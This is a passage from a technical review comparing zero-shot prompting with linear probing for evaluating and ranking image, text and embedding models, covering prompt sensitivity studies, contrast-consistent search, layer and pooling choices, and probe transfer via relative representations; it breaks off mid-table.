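In the earlier toy example, "A photo of a cat." had the embedding (1, 0), "A photo of a dog." had (0, 1), and CLIP classified a new picture at (0.80, 0.60) as a cat. Suppose a second template, "A photo of a small {label}.", leaves the cat's embedding at (1, 0) but puts the dog's at (0.64, 0.77). The dog's two embeddings average to (0.32, 0.885), which becomes (0.34, 0.94) when rescaled to length 1. The picture now scores 0.80 for cat and 0.84 for dog, so CLIP classifies it as a dog.

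Apart from the rescaling, averaging the embeddings is the same as averaging the similarity scores from all 80 templates. The researcher computes the averages only once, and classifying a picture then takes no more computation than with a single template.

Across 36 datasets, combining tailored templates with averaging raised accuracy by almost 5 points over bare class names, about as much as using four times the computing power. The choice of template therefore affects how far zero-shot prompting appears to trail a probe. For ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, the full probe led by 8.6 points. If the templates helped that model by about 5 points, the probe's lead over bare class names would have been more than 13. But templates explain little of the largest gaps. On EuroSAT, the probe led by 38 points even with templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for satellite images.

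### Large swings and rigid scoring

Studies of language models have reported much larger effects. According to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Sadrieh also cites *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), in which the 70B chat version of Llama 2 scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. These figures are extremes from large searches, so they don't measure the effect of an ordinary change of wording.

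Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute most of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. In the alternative, the model wrote an answer and another language model judged whether it meant the same as the right one. For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy across templates ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

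They also measured whether different templates rank the models in the same order. For each pair of templates, they computed Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under the two templates. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. Rigid scoring was possible only for the four open models.

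| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The judge improves agreement on all three benchmarks, but agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is still low at 0.50. Swapping the top two models with each other and the bottom two with each other would still give a higher $\rho$ of 0.6. The 0.90 for all seven models is less reassuring than it looks, because adding three closed models that clearly beat the open ones would raise the correlation without making the order of the open models any more reliable.

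Rule-based scoring can recognise equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues used such rules on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the rank agreement was 0.96 with either scoring method.

The two scoring methods in the multiple-choice comparison differ in what they measure as well as in strictness, because the rigid method uses option probabilities and the other uses written answers. Gemma's lowest accuracy, 0.25, is what guessing would give with four options. A strong preference for one option label could produce that score, much as a misplaced threshold made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything. If so, the templates changed Gemma's option probabilities, and the rigid method recorded the change correctly. The results of Hua and colleagues are good evidence that Gemma's average accuracy is steady when measured from its written answers. They don't show that its output probabilities are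 steady, and many comparisons between probes and prompts rely on those probabilities.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. This was true of 88% of questions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but for the other 27% of questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because they always took the most probable token.

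A small example with four questions and two wordings shows how both descriptions can be true.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Share of wordings answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 1 |
| B | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| C | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| D | wrong | right | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | |

Accuracy doesn't change at all, yet the answers to half the questions depend on the wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this by splitting the variance in correctness into two parts. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_i$ is the share of wordings under which the model answers question $i$ correctly, then

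$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second from wording. In the example, each term is 0.125, so wording accounts for half the variance. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each prompt only once, so some of that share could be due to chance for any model that samples its answers at random.

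The prompt changes went well beyond paraphrasing. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, for four of the eight models tested. Each figure is for the most harmful change of its type, so a typical change lowers accuracy by less.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar errors | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
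| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing had the mildest effect of any type of change for most models, which supports Hua and colleagues' view that sensible rewording seldom changes the average much. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was an exception. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The other types of change had larger effects, although some of the damage may again come from the answer format, because the models had to answer with an option's letter.

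A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption because it includes swaps between nearly tied models. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation disturbed the ranking modestly (an average correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original), while adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt disturbed it seriously (0.63 to 0.67). Asking Claude to reason step by step helped only a little, reducing its average loss under three of the most harmful changes to words from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

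Sadrieh's results suggest that finding one best wording and using it for everything usually won't work. In four models from two families, a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The interaction between template and example, which is the pattern in questions C and D above, accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average and over 70% on some tasks.

Sadrieh attributes part of this sensitivity to training. When a model trained on several phrasings of the same instruction, for 57% of the parameters at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the parameters nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Training on many paraphrases without resolving the conflicts raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variance. Both approaches change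 the model, so they don't help when measuring a frozen one.

Even when the answer stays the same, the model may reach it in a different way. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words in a question affect the log odds $v$ of the right answer. For the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the effect of the combination is

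$$I = v(\text{both words}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where each term comes from running the model with every word of the question and its answer options masked, except those named in the brackets. The last term leaves none of them visible. They compared the strongest effects under two equivalent templates. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of these effects reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even though the model gave the same answer.

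Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording, and that worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity further. In the Llama 2 results that Sadrieh cites, however, accuracy varied slightly more between prompts for the 70B model than for the 7B one. Both findings could be right, because the two studies measure different things. Qin and colleagues calculate their effects from the model's outputs for masked questions, not from its hidden states, so their results don't show how a probe would behave.

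### How wording reaches a probe

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, did look at hidden states. They put the same questions into 12 templates and followed the hidden states through the layers of models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$ of two equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They connect this distance to the output through an approximate upper limit on how much the log-probability of the right answer $y$ can change:

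$$\big|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\big| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how much the log-probability changes when the hidden state changes slightly. The distance grows so much that the limit allows the two log-probabilities to be far apart.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a loose limit only makes a large change possible. Hidden states also tend to get longer with depth, so the distance between two of them can grow even if their directions become more similar. Liu and Chu rescaled features to length 1 when they studied an image classifier, but not when they measured these distances. Their further experiment is more convincing, since the outputs varied less when they forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer.

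They also found that the template usually influenced the logits more than the question did. This need not harm a probe that always works with the same template. Suppose a new template adds the same vector $\delta$ to every hidden state. The probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w\cdot\delta$$

If a new template moves every probe score by the same amount, accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall sharply, but the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. If a probe's AUC falls under a new template, the template must have affected different questions differently.

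Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained linear probes on six models to predict the right option in general-knowledge questions from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The training prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on a shorter prompt that had only the question, the options and the word "Answer:". The average AUC fell by 0.111, from about 0.93 to 0.82.

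The same change had little effect on probes that predicted which option the model would choose. The model therefore seems to encode its upcoming answer similarly under both prompts, but to encode the correct answer differently.

Another kind of probe, which describes each hidden state by its angles to 300 reference examples, lost somewhat less AUC (0.081). When Bakker and Louizos trained this kind of probe on one model and applied it to another, the shorter prompt changed its AUC by only about 0.01. They suggest that a probe trained and tested on the same model may rely partly on features that predict well but depend on the exact prompt. They call this tentative because they tried few prompts.

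The probes stayed fixed in this test, so it can't show whether the shorter prompt removed information from the hidden states or only rearranged it. Training new probes on the shorter prompt would distinguish these possibilities. If the new probes recovered the lost 0.111, that would mean the information was still there in a different form.

### Embeddings that take instructions

Some text-embedding models also accept an instruction, such as "Classify the sentiment of this review". In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six of them on 11 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, with about 40 instructions per task. For the three classification tasks, MTEB trains a logistic regression on the embeddings of labelled texts, which is a form of linear probing. The other eight tasks involve finding relevant documents, grouping texts by topic or judging how similar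 two sentences are. They use the embeddings without training a classifier, so they are closer to zero-shot classification with CLIP.

Wording affected both kinds of task. One classification task is to detect counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews, such as a customer's wish that they had liked a product. The model KaLM scored 0.958 on it with its best instruction, which named the task, and 0.808 with its worst, "Assign a category to this text:". The classifier was trained and tested on embeddings made with the same instruction, so a prompt mismatch can't explain the 15-point difference. The instruction changed how much of the relevant information the classifier could learn to use. With more labelled texts, the classifier might have recovered some of the difference.

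The three BGE models use the same default instruction on every task, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", which suits a search engine. On two of the three classification tasks and one test of sentence similarity, their published scores were near the bottom of the range that other instructions produced. By contrast, a small Qwen3 model scored much higher on one search task with its default instruction than with most others.

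Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tested how much the choice of instructions could change the models' overall ranking. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best instructions while its rivals used their worst. No public leaderboard works that way, since each developer chooses only the instructions for their own model. When one model used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, the two leading models stayed in the top two places, though lower rankings changed. These rankings combine all 11 tasks, so they don't show whether a ranking based only on the classification tasks would be more stable.

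### Contrast-consistent search

A probe that finds what a model holds to be true regardless of the prompt would avoid many of these problems. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that also needs no labels. Its four-step method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

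1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$), and run the frozen model on both.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the most obvious difference between the two groups, which is the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability $p$ that the text is true, by minimising the loss below over all the questions.
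4. Answer a new question "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

The loss for one question is

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so this term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

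The CCS loss treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, so it doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so no CCS score could fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of CCS on ten datasets with about nine prompts each. The table shows accuracy averaged over five models, along with its standard deviation across prompts.

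| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, threshold set so that half the answers are positive | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Linear probe with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Burns and colleagues report that CCS halves prompt sensitivity, and the table supports this. But the probe trained with labels varied even less between prompts, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on consistency. Part of it may come from training, which adapted the CCS probe to every wording in the test but didn't adapt the model's own answers. They fitted CCS to all the prompts for a dataset together and subtracted the averages separately for each prompt. In a sixth model, T0, which had trained on most of these datasets, the zero-shot answers with adjusted thresholds were more accurate than CCS and varied slightly less between prompts.

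CCS also did well against a misleading prompt. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models gave about the same answers with or without the wrong examples, so the evidence for this advantage comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss isn't specific to knowledge. Let $h$ be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains the letter Q. If $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that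 training would find it.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels, and the wording of the prompt often changes what the probe detects. "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested this by asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ending each prompt at random with "Banana" or "Shed". CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice. CCS mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, failed in the same ways.

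The added text in those experiments differed from one review to the next, whereas a template's wording stays the same. A third experiment is closer to an ordinary change of wording, because Farquhar and colleagues described Alice's general attitude in the same words in every prompt. The prompts asked for the topic of a text. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's view, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues also found that unimportant details of the prompt could change which feature the methods picked up, and they see no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another.

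These findings are consistent with the low standard deviation that Burns and colleagues measured. Their prompts phrased the task in ordinary ways, and the right answer was often the most prominent difference left after step 2. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes this. If the prompt introduces a more prominent difference, CCS can find that one instead, with an equally low loss. A probe trained with labels is less prone to this error because the labels specify which difference to look for.

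## Can either method compare models of different families?

Both methods can rank models from different families, but the ranking can depend on factors that have little to do with what the models know. Probing results can change with the layer the researcher chooses and how they combine token representations, while prompting results can change with how well the wording and answer format suit each model's training.

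### Which models can each method measure?

Zero-shot prompting only works on models that take text. DINOv2 has no text encoder to turn class names into weights, so researchers can probe it but not prompt it. *Perception Encoder* (2025), the paper that introduced Meta's PE-Core models, adds probe scores to its zero-shot results for this reason.

Outsiders usually can't probe a closed model, but they can compare its zero-shot scores if its developers publish them. *Perception Encoder* includes three proprietary models, BASIC, CoCa and LiT-22B, in its zero-shot comparison because their developers had published scores, but it includes none of them in its probe comparison. Radford and colleagues couldn't include BiT-L, a large Google image model, in a few-shot comparison because Google hadn't released it, though they were certain it would have beaten the best rival they tested.

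One way around this is to compare one model's prompted accuracy with another model's probe accuracy, as Radford and colleagues did for CLIP and ResNet-50, which can't be prompted. Zero-shot CLIP beat a fully trained probe of ResNet-50 on 16 of 27 datasets. It led by more than 20 points on cars and food, and trailed by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft. This comparison helps someone who has no labels and wants to know whether CLIP is accurate enough to use. It doesn't show which model has the better features, because CLIP's probe scores far higher than its prompt on flowers and aircraft.

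### Sixty-six image models on 27 datasets

For their main comparison, Radford and colleagues probed 66 image models, including CLIP, on all 27 datasets. They chose linear probes over fine-tuning, which usually gives higher accuracy, partly because fine-tuning changes a model's features to suit each dataset and so can hide a failure to learn good general features during pre-training. Fine-tuning also has many settings, and tuning them better for one model than for another can make the ranking misleading.

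A linear probe has few settings. Radford and colleagues took the features just before each model's own classifier, fitted a logistic regression to them with the same software, and tuned only the regularisation strength, searching values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{6}$ on validation images. With 66 models and 27 datasets, they still had to tune 1,782 probes.

The ranking depended on the datasets. Radford and colleagues began with 12 that other researchers had already used for such comparisons, so that no one would suspect them of choosing tests that favour CLIP. They then added 15 more, with tasks such as reading text in a picture, recognising traffic signs and guessing which country a photo came from.

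The best CLIP model led the best earlier model by an average of 2.6 points on the 12 datasets and 5 points on all 27, which implies a lead of about 7 points on the added 15. SimCLRv2, trained on unlabelled images, scored below BiT-M, trained on labelled images, on the original 12 datasets but above it on all 27.

Radford and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the original 12 datasets favour models trained on ImageNet, because their tasks overlap with it. The earlier model with the highest average, an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, did best relative to CLIP on ImageNet itself. CLIP led the EfficientNet by 14.7 points on German traffic signs, and ImageNet has a single class for all traffic and street signs, which could teach a model to ignore the differences between them. But Radford and colleagues picked the other 15 datasets themselves and built two of them, so the longer list isn't neutral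 either. A probe score partly depends on how closely the test resembles what the model was trained to distinguish.

The ranking may also depend on the number of labels. A BiT-M model had the best probe outside the CLIP family with 16 labelled pictures per class, but the EfficientNet beat it by almost 5 points with all the labels. The 16-shot average covers only 20 of the datasets, though, so some of the reversal could come from the excluded datasets.

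### Layers, width and pooling

Probing every model at its last layer is a simple and common rule, but it doesn't treat all models equally. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 probes to measure how much the probe's location matters. They also looked inside the layers. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for these models, has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token separately. A normalisation step before each one rescales the numbers.

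The table shows average accuracy on 24 text-classification tasks for five of the nine language models tested. The middle column gives accuracy at a fixed location, the normalised hidden state just before the feedforward step, 60% of the way through the model.

| Model | Last layer's output | Fixed location at 60% | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
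| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

At the last layer, Qwen3 8B trails two much smaller models from other families. At each model's best location, it ties with one and slightly beats the other. The rest of the ranking hardly changes, so using the last layer distorts the comparison but doesn't make it useless. Odonnat and colleagues chose each model's best location using test scores, so the best-location results are upper limits. They also picked the fixed location after seeing results for these same models, so it may suit a new family less well.

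For image models, the best layer also depends on the task. *Perception Encoder* reports a test that connected a language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 of the largest PE-Core model, which has 50 layers, through a small trained projection. On questions about documents and charts, the scores were 65.5, 65.9 and 56.6, so the last layer scored more than 9 points below layer 47. On general questions about pictures, layers 47 and 50 were equally good. DINOv2's performance at reading text peaks in the middle of the network and then falls sharply.

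These results complicate the argument that fine-tuning hides poor features. When the developers trained PE-Core further, together with a language model, its last layer became the best one for every category of language task they tested. Before this training, the model already had good features a few layers before the last, and the last-layer score understated how useful the model would be after fine-tuning.

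The last-layer rule lowers probe scores by different amounts for models trained in different ways. Odonnat and colleagues compared four families of image encoder at the same size, about 307 million parameters, on 18 datasets. Probing at the best location for each dataset instead of the last layer added an average of 4.4 points for a classifier trained on labelled photos, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.8 for AIMv2, which learns partly by writing captions, and 1.7 for DINOv3. The order of the families by average score stayed the same, but the order on individual datasets could change. On Quickdraw, a dataset of hand-drawn sketches, DINOv2 trailed DINOv3 by 1.4 points at the last layer and tied with it at the best location. The families also differ in their training data, so these differences can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

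Differences in width also make the comparison unequal. A linear probe has one weight per class for every number in the representation, so a wider representation gives it more ways to fit the labels. The six language models that Bakker and Louizos probed on general-knowledge questions have between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers per token, but there were only about 490 training questions for TruthfulQA. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can generally fit any two-way labelling, including a random one, so the result depends heavily on the regularisation at any of these widths.

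Width alone can't explain why some locations work better than others, however. In the image models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the best location was most often inside the feedforward step, which is usually several times as wide as the layer's output (4,096 numbers against 1,024 in PE-Core-L). In their language models, the best location was nearly always the normalised state before that step, which is no wider than the layer's output.

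Researchers also have to turn many tokens into one list of numbers, a step called pooling. Some image encoders have an extra token, the CLS token, that summarizes the picture. Others, such as AIMv2, don't, so researchers usually average the patches. An attention probe instead learns which patches to weight most, which makes it more than a linear classifier. On ImageNet, it raised DINOv2's score from 86.5% to 87.2% and that of the largest PE-Core model from 89.5% to 89.8%. These gains are small, but they matter because leading models also differ by small amounts. In the same comparison, AIMv2 scored 89.5% with an attention probe, which equals PE-Core's linear score but is below its attention score.

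### Putting prompts on a common footing

Prompting doesn't require choosing a layer, because the answer comes from the model's output layer. But it can make comparisons unequal in other ways, such as when models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a log-probability of −2 and "Volgograd" one of −6. Both treat "Paris" as one token, but the first model splits "Volgograd" into two tokens and the second splits it into four. Summing the token log-probabilities makes "Paris" the answer for both models. Dividing by the number of tokens gives "Volgograd" −3 in the first model and −1.5 in the second, so only the second model appears to choose "Volgograd", even though its probabilities match the first model's. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this problem, because an answer's length in bytes doesn't depend on the model.

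Training also affects how a model responds to a prompt. A base model continues text, while a model trained to follow instructions is built for conversation, in a layout that differs between families. The same prompt can therefore match the format one model was trained on but not another's. Giving each family its own prompt, as Gekhman and colleagues did for Gemma, avoids putting a model at a disadvantage, but it means the models are compared on different wording. A required answer format can favour some families in the same way.

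In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the instruction altogether. Their prompt is a list of examples, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", from which the model has to infer that the next item is a year of birth. This also prevents a template from giving away part of the answer. They point out that in an earlier set of templates, "is elected" does better than "has the position of", perhaps because it rules out unelected posts such as professor.

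The method needs many correct examples. Given one example, Llama 2 7B followed the name of the physicist Peter Grünberg with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. Given four, it wrote 1939, the year he was born. When most of the example years were wrong, it wrote 2007 again.

Wu and colleagues compared their list with existing templates on four open models. In one test the models wrote freely, and in the other they ranked 100 possible answers.

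| Prompt | Free writing | Choice from 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Templates found by automatic search | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Templates written by people | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| List of examples | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The list beats hand-written templates by 16 points when the model writes its answer freely, but by only 7 when the model can't get the answer format wrong. More than half of the list's advantage in free writing therefore seems to come from showing the model what an answer looks like.

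They used the same kind of list to test 49 open models on 20,000 facts covering 50 relations. Larger models knew more than smaller ones, and the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families knew more than other families. Models from one family differed in which facts they knew, even when their training data was the same. Fine-tuned models yielded fewer facts than their base models.

That last result shows the limits of a shared format. Fine-tuning may have erased some facts, but the format may also favor base models, because a bare list of names and years looks much more like the text they continue than like a conversation. The list also tests more than knowledge, since a model that is poor at inferring a pattern from examples will score low even on facts it knows. Finally, the examples are labelled data, which can show a model which answers are common, as it did for the trained prompts in Zhong and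 colleagues' study.

Models are easier to compare on equal terms when the researcher trains them. *LeVLJEPA* uses one fixed prompt template for all three of its encoders, without averaging over templates. This lowers every zero-shot score, but no model gains an advantage from better-written prompts. The template could still suit one training objective better than another.

### Do the two methods rank models alike?

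Three of the models in *Perception Encoder* have both a zero-shot and a linear-probe score on ImageNet, and both scores rank them in the same order. InternVL-C has 83.2% zero-shot and 88.2% with a linear probe, EVA 18B has 83.8% and 88.9%, and the largest PE-Core model has 85.4% and 89.5%. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. The correlation of 0.82 in Radford and colleagues' paper doesn't help here because it was measured across datasets, not models.

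The encoders in *LeVLJEPA* allow a stricter test because they differ only in training objective. SigLIP's loss is contrastive, like CLIP's, while LeVLJEPA's objective uses only matching pairs and trains each encoder to predict the other's embedding. The table includes two other measurements. In one, a linear probe labels each patch of a picture separately, and the score is the overlap with the true regions. In the other, a frozen language model answers questions about pictures, and only the projection between it and the frozen encoder is trained.

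| Training objective | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Probe of whole picture, ImageNet | Probe of each patch | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 50.8 | 66.3 | 19.2 | 49.2 |
| CLIP | 47.3 | 65.8 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.5 | 65.4 | 23.2 | 54.2 |

On ImageNet, the prompt and the whole-picture probe rank the objectives in the same order, but the gap between first and last is 8.3 points with the prompt and 0.9 with the probe. The two methods produce the same order on one of three other datasets.

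Both methods rank the three encoders in the reverse of their order on question answering, which was the same on all three benchmarks and with a second language model. A linear probe of each patch gives the correct order. The language model receives all the patches, while the whole-picture probe receives only a single summary of them, so the pooling, rather than linear probing itself, seems to cause the failure, though three encoders are too few to settle this.

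Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, put each of 26 frozen encoders into a VLM with the same language model and training data, and also probed each encoder on 13 sets of pictures. They were mainly interested in state-space models, which scan a picture patch by patch and keep a running summary. VMamba, for example, scans in four directions. The table shows some of the 15 encoders that other researchers had trained on ImageNet at the same resolution. The task in the last column is to locate the object that a phrase describes.

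| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Average probe score | VLM: questions | VLM: locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.8 | 39.2 | 57.3 | 17.8 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 49.9 | 57.2 | 13.9 |
| MaxViT-T | 83.4 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| MaxViT-B | 84.9 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 11.4 |
| MambaVision-T | 82.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 21.0 |
| MambaVision-L | 85.0 | 49.3 | 56.9 | 31.5 |
| VMamba-T | 82.6 | 73.7 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
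| VMamba-S | 83.6 | 79.5 | 62.4 | 39.2 |

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla conclude that probing only partly explains how the finished VLM performs, and their scores suggest that how much it explains depends on the task. Across the 15 encoders, probe score has a rank correlation of 0.88 with question answering but −0.09 with locating objects. ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of only 0.09 with question answering. MaxViT-B has one of the best probe scores but is almost the worst at locating objects. They argue that training on classification teaches large models to keep information about what is in a picture and discard information about where it is, and that a probe that uses one summary of each picture can't detect that loss.

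The 0.88 correlation probably makes the probe look better than it is. It comes mostly from differences between families, and the probe often ranks models within a family in the wrong order. For example, ViT-B has a much better probe score than ViT-S but makes a slightly worse VLM. The correlation with question answering falls to 0.59 when the 11 encoders further trained to find or outline objects are included, although those encoders also received larger images.

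Some of the probe scores look too low as well. MambaVision-T classifies 82.3% of ImageNet photos correctly, and ImageNet has more than 100 classes of dog. Yet a probe on its features identified the correct breed for only 18.3% of the animals in a dataset of cats and dogs. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla trained every probe for the same number of rounds at the same learning rate, which may not have suited features on a different scale. They also used the CLS token where an encoder had one and averaged the patch features otherwise, so pooling differed between families.

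The finished VLM's scores also depend on more than the encoder's quality, including which stage of the encoder supplies the features. The hierarchical encoders have four stages, and the main comparison uses the third. MaxViT-T beats MambaVision-T on questions by 4.4 points with features from the third stage, but loses by 3.8 with features from the fourth. The shape of the pictures can have an even larger effect. With the same encoder, a version of VMamba-T trained to detect objects, the VLM scored 14.9 at locating objects in wide pictures and 44.5 in square ones.

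### Why a probe can't simply be moved to another model

All these comparisons train a new probe for each model. Using one probe for every model would remove differences in fitting, but a probe's weights are meaningful only for the model it was trained on. If the second model has wider hidden states, the probe has too few weights to apply to them. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary linear probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, but the probes still did no better than chance.

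The reason is that models can store the same information along different directions. Suppose one model represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0), while another uses (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly in the first model and scores every statement 0 in the second. The angles, however, are the same in both models, with 0° between two true statements and 180° between a true and a false one. More generally, if a rotation $Q$ turns the first model's hidden states into the second's, then

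$$(Qh)\cdot(Qa) = h \cdot a$$

so the angle between any two hidden states $h$ and $a$ stays the same, even though $w \cdot Qh$ can be quite different from $w \cdot h$.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, use this fact. Bakker and Louizos ran every model on the same reference examples, or anchors, $a_1, \dots, a_k$. They joined the hidden states from all the layers into one long list, $g(x)$, and described each new input by its angles to the anchors:

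$$r_j(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}$$

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers per input, whatever its width and depth. A probe trained on one model's numbers can run on another's, and nobody has to choose a layer. The new model needs no labels, only one run over the anchors.

Real models don't differ by an exact rotation, so whether this works has to be tested experimentally. The table gives AUCs averaged over the target models. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos used the source model whose probe had transferred best to the other models for which they had labels.

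| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Angle probe, same model | Angle probe from another model |
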